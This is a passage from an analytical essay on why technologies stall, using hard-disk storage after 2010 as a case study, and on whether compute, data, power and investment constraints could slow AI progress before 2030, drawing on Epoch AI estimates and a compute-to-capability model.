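where $V$ is the grain's volume, $K$ its magnetic hardness, $kT$ the thermal energy and $\tau_0$ about a billionth of a second. If $KV$ is 40 times $kT$, a grain keeps its state for more than seven years on average. Halving its volume reduces the ratio to 20, and the grain then lasts half a second. Makers can compensate with a magnetically harder material, but eventually the write head's field becomes too weak to change it.

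Engineers knew about this limit long before the stall. A list at the Computer History Museum includes several papers from 2000 to 2003 on reaching one terabit per square inch, including one on whether it was feasible. Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures imply that products passed that density around 2016, so someone could have named the cause of the stall and the approximate density a decade ahead. But such warnings had been unreliable. Frey and Sun write that the projected limit of magnetic storage had itself grown exponentially over time.

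A better clue was the absence of a working successor. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses a laser to heat a spot on the disk so that the head can write to a very hard material. DSHR's Blog (2016) reproduces a 2008 Seagate roadmap in which HAMR replaces the existing method in 2009. Seagate began shipping HAMR drives in quantity only in early 2025 (DSHR's Blog, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, 2026). Density growth slowed sharply around 2010, about a year after the successor was due. An analyst could have seen in 2009 that HAMR was late, but probably couldn't have predicted a delay of sixteen years.

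In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40 per cent of the world's capacity to make disks (DSHR's Blog, 2017), and prices jumped. The slowdown had begun in 2010, so the floods can't explain the whole stall. DSHR's Blog (2016) reports that by 2014 storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. A price that falls by 40 per cent a year drops by a factor of 7.7 in four years, so a sevenfold gap means that prices had hardly fallen since 2010. Nobody could have predicted the date of the floods, but they mostly affected price, so an analyst who tracked density would have been less likely to mistake a temporary shock for the cause of the stall.

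Disk makers were merging at the same time. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies how a dozen global producers became three between 1996 and 2016. Igami and Uetake (2019), in slides on the same research, measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Three equal firms would score 3,333. The industry's score rose from 2,459 in 2011 to 3,832 in 2013, so the last big increase came after density growth had slowed.

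They also simulated different merger rules. Blocking every merger once six firms remained, instead of three, raised the total number of innovations by only 3.5 per cent. Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly lowered it by 7 per cent. These results depend on their model of how firms compete, but they suggest that mergers had a small effect on innovation. Some of the mergers may have been a response to the technical problem. One industry executive told them companies had to pool their people to achieve further breakthroughs.

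Flash memory probably prolonged the stall by taking customers from disk makers. They shipped about 600 million drives in 2010 and, by one analyst's estimate, would ship about 150 million in 2025 (DSHR's Blog, 2025). TrendFocus, a market research firm, reports that the shrinking consumer market led disk makers to cut development budgets and choose fewer, less risky projects. In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* had instead predicted that small disks would replace flash in phones and cameras.

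The magnetic limit and the late successor best explain the stall's timing. The loss of customers helps explain why it lasted so long, though this is hard to separate from the difficulty of HAMR. Three years after the slowdown began, Decad, Fontana and Hetzler (2013) correctly warned in *The Impact of Areal Density and Millions of Square Inches* that the old rate of price decline would not continue. They cited slower density growth and manufacturers' reluctance to invest in new capacity.

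The stall may now be ending. Seagate has started shipping 40-terabyte HAMR drives, and Rosenthal thinks HAMR could speed up density growth considerably. Prices are a poor guide to whether it does, because demand from AI data centres has pushed them up sharply in 2026.

### Can patents predict slow improvement?

The signs in the table come from the histories of individual technologies. Some researchers have instead looked across many technologies for measurable features associated with slow or fast improvement.

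*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) tested patent-based predictors of how fast technologies improve. The best predictor was the centrality of the earlier patents that a technology's patents cite. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Technologies that build on central patents tend to improve faster, and this measure accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement rates.

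*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the observed and estimated rates of improvement for each technology. The estimate is within a factor of two of the observed rate for 21 of the 30, and the median error is a factor of 1.5. Some errors are much larger. Genome sequencing improved by 34 per cent a year, against an estimate of 13 per cent, and computing improved by 39 per cent, against an estimate of 177 per cent.

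The method separates slow technologies from fast ones fairly well. Eleven of the 30 had observed rates below 10 per cent a year, and all eleven had estimates below 20 per cent, though the estimates were too high for ten of them. Triulzi and colleagues used these 30 technologies to choose their predictor, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

It is much less useful for predicting stalls, because it produces one average rate without a date. The observed rates also come only from record-breaking performances. A technology that stops improving sets no new records, so a stall at the end of a series adds no points and leaves the measured rate unchanged. For magnetic storage, the data end in 2003. The observed rate is 38 per cent a year and the patent estimate 26. Disk density later grew by 8.5 per cent. (The earlier figures measure bits per unit of volume, so the comparison is approximate.)

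Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method in 2021 to 1,757 groups of patents, which cover nearly all American patents. MIT News describes the result as predictions for nearly all definable technologies. Hardly any of these groups has a performance series long enough to check its prediction, so the original 30 remain the main evidence that the method works.

### Complexity, customisation and size

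Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt proposed in 2020 that two features of an energy technology affect how fast it gets cheaper: how complex its design is, as in the model of linked components, and how much makers have to adapt it to each site or customer. Solar modules are simple and nearly identical everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and need a lot of site-specific work. An analyst can judge both features before any cost history exists. But the judgement is partly subjective, and people who know that solar got cheap may rate it as simpler than they would have in 1970.

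Unit size is easier to measure. In separate 2020 studies, Charlie Wilson's team and Bart Sweerts's team found that energy technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. One plausible reason is that smaller units give manufacturers more chances to learn. A gigawatt of nuclear power may take only one reactor, while a gigawatt of solar power takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, or about 21 doublings from the first panel.

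These are correlations with a lot of scatter, and small products differ from large ones in other ways. For example, they usually face lighter safety rules and have more competing makers. Published learning rates also come mostly from technologies that sold well enough for somebody to keep records, so small products that failed are probably missing.

Hard disks show the limits of using unit size and customisation to predict stalls. A disk drive is small, standardised and made by the hundred million. One former industry executive called it a "completely undifferentiated product" in an interview with Igami. Both features would have pointed to fast improvement, which was correct for fifty years but wrong after 2010, even though neither feature had changed.

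### Do experts do better than models?

Another option is to ask experts for a range of future costs. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for a few energy technologies with ranges from simple models, including Moore's law and Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, which suggests that the experts were too confident. Nearly all the methods underestimated progress.

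This is reasonable evidence for starting from a model, but weak evidence about stalls. The sample was small, all the outcomes came from one year, and strong government support had been driving down the cost of several of the technologies. Models that extend past trends have an advantage in such a period. Kryder and Kim's forecast for disks also extended a past trend and was far too optimistic. Experts can use facts that a price series leaves out, such as a successor's missed launch date, but Meng and colleagues did not test whether experts use such facts well.

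### The missing comparison

Most of the stalls in the first table were included because they were already known to be stalls. They can show how often a sign came before a stall, but a forecaster needs to know how often a stall follows the sign.

Suppose 30 of 100 technologies stall within a decade, roughly the base rate in the AI Impacts survey, and a sign appears before 24 of those stalls. If the sign also appears in 28 of the 70 technologies that keep improving, then 52 technologies have it and 46 per cent of them stall. If it appears in only 7 of the 70, then 31 have it and 77 per cent of them stall. A historian who studies only the 30 stalls would find the sign in 24 of them in both cases, and so could not tell how often it misleads.

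The four false alarms among the table's fourteen entries do not provide an estimate of the false alarm rate, because they were included only because people remember them. Nobody counted all the technologies that had the same signs and went on improving.

Knowing the outcome also changes which signs look important. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more predictable, and the facts that fitted it as more relevant, than the others did. HAMR's delay likewise looks like an obvious warning now, but a reader in 2009 would have seen it among many other late products, most of which had no lasting effect on any trend.

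A fair test would list technologies and their warning signs first, then wait to see which ones stalled. Researchers could also run the test on old documents, if the person recording the signs did not know what happened next. Gerber and colleagues' study of narrowing yield gaps comes closest, because it compared places with the sign to places without it.

### Ranking the signs

The table orders the signs from most to least reliable. The order is partly a judgement, because the evidence for most of the signs is anecdotal.

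| Sign | Lead time | Reliability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow-improving part takes a growing share of the cost | Several years or more | Good, unless someone finds a way around the slow part | Arithmetic, supported by solar roofs and coal power |
| Farm yields approach the attainable yield | Up to about a decade | Moderate, with many false alarms | Tested against a comparison group, but only for crops |
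| Several ways to improve run out together and no successor is on sale | One to five years | Probably good for the cause, poor for the duration | Anecdotal: processor clocks and hard disks |
| The next step costs more than the field can afford | About a decade | Probably good where few bodies pay | Anecdotal: colliders |
| Buyers keep choosing an expensive product over a cheaper one | Decades | Helps to identify the obstacle but not when it will go | Anecdotal: rockets and telephone equipment |
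| Patents, unit size and complexity point to slow progress | Decades | Fair for average speed, untested for stalls | 30 technologies for patents, mostly energy for the others |
| The price premium for the best product falls | Unknown | Unknown | Theory only |
| A calculation puts one limit close by | Decades | Poor | Anecdotal: false alarms in lithography, flash and early magnetic storage |
| Research effort per gain rises | Decades | Poor as a warning of a stall | Good data on effort, few on what followed |
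| The trend metric itself flattens | None | Poor until many years have passed | Statistical tests on many technologies |

Even a poor early sign can help in deciding which technologies to watch. In about 2000, when engineers were debating the magnetic limit, a company that bought a lot of disk storage could have started watching the technology without changing its plans. By 2010, when HAMR was a year late and density growth was slowing, it would have been sensible to stop budgeting for prices to fall by 40 per cent a year.

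## Which of these causes could slow the growth of AI's compute, data, energy and investment?

AI developers and their investors are in much the same position as that buyer of disk storage, but the sums are larger and the trends are faster. They depend on computing power ("compute"), data for models to learn from, electricity, and the money that pays for all three. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that uses chip sales, company accounts, permits and satellite images. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, its *AI data centers* for the largest sites, and its comparison of five cloud companies' accounts.

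| Input | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | – |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar of chips | 1.49× | 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 2024 |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7× | 2023 |
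| Cash those companies earn from operations | 1.23× | 2023 |

Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold. The same calculation for capital spending, which grows 1.7-fold a year, gives 2.5, which matches the growth in computing power sold. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from higher spending. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would increase the computing power sold by about 50 per cent a year.

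Growth in sales of computing power has already slowed from its 2023 pace, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but this later slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive. Performance per dollar also moves in steps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

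### The warning of 2022

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, warned that the growth of training compute would soon slow. OpenAI had found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that, at this pace, training a single model would cost more than the output of the American economy by about 2026. They also cited the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of splitting one training run across many processors.

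The warning that the old pace could not last was right, but rapid growth did not end. Training compute has still grown about fivefold a year on average since 2020. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, a 200-fold increase in 39 months, or 5.1-fold a year.

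The 2022 warning that rising costs would slow AI's growth was a false alarm, mostly because spending had so much room to grow. The largest training runs that year cost something like ten million dollars, so their cost could rise a thousandfold before it strained the richest companies. There is less room now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI capital spending at close to 1 trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If spending keeps growing much faster than the economy, costs will slow AI's growth at some point.

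### How the forecasts for 2030 are doing

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four bottlenecks would allow by 2030. The limits were $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP for electric power, $9 \times 10^{29}$ for chip production, $2 \times 10^{30}$ for data, and $3 \times 10^{31}$ for the time signals take to travel between chips. They concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible.

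Each of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but this matters less than it seems. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error moves the date at which it reaches a limit by

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} = 1.7 \text{ years}$$

The highest limit is 150 times the lowest, but growth at the forecast rate would reach it only 3.6 years later. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the limits.

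Grok 4's training run was 1/400 of the projected size. If nobody had trained a larger model by the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to reach the projected size by the end of 2030, which is slightly slower than the trend. The largest run so far is probably bigger than Grok 4's, because developers have disclosed little about their models since early 2025.

There should also be enough chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Running all of them for three months at 30 per cent efficiency would provide about $4.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2029, a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP will need roughly a tenth of the world's AI chips for three months,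 and one company could plausibly have that many.

In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI extended the trends again and projected that training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On its website, the group lists one of the largest data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, at about 35 billion dollars and 1.1 gigawatts. Costs would have to double several more times to reach the projected level. So far, the trends have matched both forecasts.

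### Bigger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI nevertheless expected the growth of compute to slow soon. Small developers can rent chips within days, but larger ones have to wait for someone to build something:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
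| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The first and last rows are four tenfold increases apart. Those increases add four to five years in total, or about a year each. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. If the extra year raised that to 2.4 years, growth would fall to 2.6-fold a year.

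The essay predicts a larger effect, assuming investors will build in stages and wait for each stage to show a return before funding the next. OpenAI's compute was then worth about 15 billion dollars and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars by around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect, though. Near the end it gives eight months for each tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is plausible.

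The slowdown has not shown up in spending so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Part of this growth comes from higher prices, as the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Investors have also been less willing to wait than the essay assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), they lent nearly 50 billion dollars for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than 9 billion a year.

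Construction lead times are useful to a forecaster. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the record holders of 2028 are already under construction or at least announced. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion before then, the record will have doubled about every 11 months, compared with every 7 months recently. Another company could still build a larger site unexpectedly fast, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days. Developers can also train one model across several sites.

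### The limits of taking a larger share

The leading AI developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which is possible only while their share of that total rises. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The rest went to research, other companies' models, and tasks such as choosing which posts appear in a social media feed.

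If a group of labs has a share $s$ of the total and its compute grows by a factor $g_L$ a year while the world's grows by $g_W$, it will use everything after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g_L/g_W)}$$

years. With a share of a quarter, fourfold growth and 2.5-fold growth for the world, this is 2.9 years, or late 2028. If the labs grow only threefold a year, it takes 7.6 years. The labs will never get the whole supply, so the squeeze should begin somewhat earlier than the formula gives.

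Their growth would then fall towards the world's rate. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year with a constant share, capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. From $777 billion in 2026, it would reach about $15 trillion in 2029, nearly half the size of the American economy. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Training runs could keep growing for longer than the labs' total compute. Final training runs account for less than a quarter of research compute at each of three developers (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. A company that uses a fifth of its research compute for its final run could in principle make that run five times larger without new chips, which equals a full year of growth. It could do this only once, and it would have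 to give up its experiments.

### A handful of suppliers

Almost all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that ASML delivers its equipment 12 to 18 months after an order and that expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years. The memory chips that AI processors need come from three companies. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports a warning by the investment bank Jefferies that a shortage has given these companies unprecedented power over prices.

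As with electric utilities and rocket makers, the lack of competition need not stop progress, but it does make suppliers careful. A company that starts a factory today has to guess demand in 2031, and if it guesses too high, it will be left with an unused factory worth tens of billions of dollars. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, predicts that manufacturers will expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. The supply of computing power can still rise quickly when a better chip design is ready. In one quarter of 2026, the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled, although the number of chips rose by only 65 per cent.

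An accident or a war could also interrupt the growth of AI compute. Floods in Thailand in 2011 disrupted the world's hard disk supply for months, and AI chip production is even more concentrated. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, existing chips would keep working, but growth would stop almost immediately. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of that year. An analyst can identify this dependence on Taiwan but cannot predict when an earthquake or a blockade would happen.

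The customers are concentrated too. Five companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much as one parliament could cancel a collider, two or three of these companies could slow the whole industry if they decided to invest less.

### Power and the queue for the grid

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, twice as much as now (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)). In its November 2026 outlook, the agency also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026)). If those sites ran at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, most of the projected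 increase.

This projection can't be right if AI's power use keeps growing at its recent pace. An earlier IEA report projected that demand from AI data centres would triple by 2030, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Ostrovsky writes that AI's power needs have been doubling roughly every year, and at that pace they would triple in 1.6 years. Either the IEA's projection is much too low or the growth of AI's power use will slow sharply before 2028. The agency underestimated solar power for many years, so its projection is weak evidence of a ceiling. But the recent pace has to end fairly soon. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, and the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's power needs doubled every year, they would reach that total by late 2032.

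Grid connections are the most immediate problem. In some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole region's current peak demand (Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026)). In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the national peak. Such a queue is a poor measure of what developers will build, because they often apply in several places for one project, but it does show that new applicants will wait a long time.

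Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power, usually from natural gas. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Developers wait five years for a gas turbine and two to three for a transformer. AI data centres are also hard for a small power plant to supply. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings in their power demand of more than half their rated load within a second.

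Ostrovsky thinks that American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand, because power is cheap compared with chips. A company that has bought chips will pay almost anything to run them. He also cites an estimate that the grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, all at times of peak demand. These are good reasons to doubt that the price of power will stop companies, but they cannot get turbines that have not been built yet, however much they pay.

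Regulation could delay projects further. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. When xAI hurried to power its first Memphis site, it used gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nearby nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply. A city that refused permits for such turbines would add years to a project, though the developer might go elsewhere.

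The most reliable sign in the ranking above, a slow-improving part taking a growing share of the cost, does not point to a stall here. Lenders provided about 34.5 billion dollars for roughly a gigawatt of Anthropic's chips and 10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, so the buildings make up a little under a quarter of the combined cost. At the largest sites, computing power per watt has been improving about 1.43-fold a year, nearly as fast as computing power per dollar of chips. If construction costs per gigawatt stay the same, the buildings' share will rise only from about 24 to 27 per cent in five years.

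### Has AI run out of text?

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news and Wikipedia, before 2026. They estimated that this text totalled between 4.6 and 17 trillion words. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than the upper estimate, and developers went on to use even more.

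The forecast went wrong in the same way as early predictions of lithography's limits. It treated "high-quality" as a fixed property of a text, but developers learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to replace the curated collections. They could also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

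Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024. They now estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected models to use all of it at some time between 2026 and 2032. That period has only just begun, so the revised forecast cannot yet be called right or wrong. Developers of the best models no longer publish how much text they use, but a standard rule gives an idea. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a training run of $C$ operations makes the best use of its compute with about

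$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

tokens. Because of the square root, data needs grow only 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. A run the size of Grok 4's would call for about 41 trillion tokens, and one of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP for about 820 trillion. That is nearly three times the estimated stock, but less than the stock used four times over. In practice many developers train smaller models on more text than this rule suggests, because such models are cheaper to run, and they would reach the limit sooner.

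Developers also have substitutes that were barely in use in 2022. One is synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this does not happen if the human text stays in the training data. Qwen3's training data included synthetic mathematics and computer code, so the method already works at scale for at least some subjects.

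The other substitute is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much this can improve reasoning when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The model produces its own attempts, so the main shortage becomes good problems with reliable checks, which are easy to make for code but hard to make for business strategy. AI therefore has a working successor to human text before the text runs out, an advantage hard disks lacked in 2010. A shortage of text now looks like the least likely of these causes to slow AI before 2030, although reinforcement learning adds to the demand for compute.

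### Where the money comes from

The five large cloud companies (hyperscalers) paid for most of the expansion out of their own earnings, but their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after its investments in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Once spending exceeds cash flow, companies have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity. All five companies were still profitable, so the shortfall would limit how they can pay for expansion but not necessarily force them to stop.

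Stock market analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from 416 billion dollars in 2025 to 777 billion in 2026 and 1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between 1.1 and 1.2 trillion until 2030. The table shows how this would affect the world's AI compute, assuming that all spending on AI chips follows the same path, that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, and that nobody retires old chips.

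| Year | Hyperscaler spending (billion dollars) | World AI compute at year end (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 416 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 777 | 57 | 2.9× |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 135 | 2.4× |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 263 | 1.9× |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 436 | 1.7× |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 719 | 1.6× |

There would still be 36 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2025. A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP at the start of 2030 would need about a fifth of the world's chips, instead of a tenth, for three months, which is harder but still possible.

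The consensus forecast for AI spending deserves limited trust. In January, analysts expected about 485 billion dollars of spending for 2026, and by July they expected about 730 billion. Their estimate rose by about half in six months, so their figure for 2030 is mostly a guess.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and lenders' behaviour gives this view some support. Of the 34.5 billion dollars for Anthropic's chips, investors lent 4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent interest without a guarantee. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on the remaining 30 billion, most of which pays 5.75 per cent. But Broadcom offers the guarantee because it profits from the sale, and it would have to pay out just when its own sales were falling. Telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent also helped to finance their customers in the late 1990s, and lost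 heavily when those customers failed.

### Do buyers have enough AI?

Spending can keep growing only if there is demand for AI. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that the revenues of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5 per cent in 2025, while their capital spending grew by 60 per cent. Those revenues are a rough measure of demand for AI because they include advertising, shopping and office software. AI developers' sales grew far faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to more than 47 billion by May 2026.

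Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI compute with demand. It calculates that the number of tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with a large open model is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year. In late 2025 there was still spare capacity for short requests, but at these rates a fivefold surplus would disappear in a year and a half.

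The comparison is rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and falling prices account for part of the growth. Token counts also don't measure value, since a programming agent that reads the same files twenty times uses many tokens to do one job. Capacity may also be growing faster than the estimate, since Epoch AI found in November that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

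Prices are better evidence, and in the first half of 2026 they showed no sign of overshoot among the heaviest users. Rents for AI chips were rising even though better chips kept coming out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best model from eight months earlier. Buyers would not pay that much more for a model eight months ahead if they already had all the ability they could use.

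Many ordinary users, by contrast, may already get as good an answer as they want to a question about the weather. More than 90 per cent of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, and ChatGPT by default sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The usage limits on paid subscriptions could have more than one cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes Anthropic's limits to a shortage of servers, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a flat monthly fee makes some limit necessary, because a customer who uses ten times as much costs ten times as much to serve.

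So overshoot may already exist in casual conversation, even though demand from programmers and companies still exceeds supply. New uses have repeatedly sustained demand for faster computers and networks after existing uses no longer needed more speed, and agents are a new use of this kind. The clearest early sign that agents were no longer sustaining demand would be a shrinking price premium for the best model combined with falling chip rents. Both figures are available long before a company reports lower capital spending.

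### A slowdown before 2030?

Researchers at the same organisation disagree. *Trends in AI* predicts that training compute, costs and power will keep growing through 2030. The essay on lead times predicted that this growth would slow soon, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* calls the scaling of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". They disagree partly because they use different metrics. The largest training run can keep growing fivefold a year for some time while the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, because one run still uses a small part of the total.

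Overall growth seems somewhat more likely than not to slow before 2030, most likely because of money. Chips, turbines and grid connections all have waiting lists of customers ready to pay, and suppliers with waiting lists usually expand. But spending will have to slow unless AI revenue replaces the cloud companies' other earnings as the source of funding. Similar warnings since 2022 have a poor record, which is a reason not to put the odds much above even.

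People who expect no slowdown are in effect counting on AI revenue. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in at least $72 billion a year in revenue. If that triples every year, it will match the cloud companies' total 2026 capital spending by the middle of 2028. If it only doubles every year, it will take until the autumn of 2029, and by then the cloud companies would have invested several trillion dollars more.

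## Would slower inputs, or anything else, stall AI capabilities?

If money for compute runs short before 2030, progress in AI capabilities will slow only as far as it depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how strong that dependence is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same years.

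### Why compute counts twice

In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

An algorithm that is twice as efficient is therefore worth as much as twice the compute. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The model is much like the growth model that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips, with experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, algorithms improve at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute.

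More compute thus means both bigger training runs and better algorithms. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate $g$, the time horizon grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when $AC$ rises by 1 per cent. Since both growth rates had been roughly constant, $\varepsilon$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth drops to 2.2-fold a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, each doubling will take 14 months.

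Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\varepsilon$ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so if $\varepsilon$ is constant, their time horizons should lie on a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation in 30 data points. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and training text raised this to 95 per cent.

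But the line flattened slightly at the top, and many of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It also does not cover the second equation, in which experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

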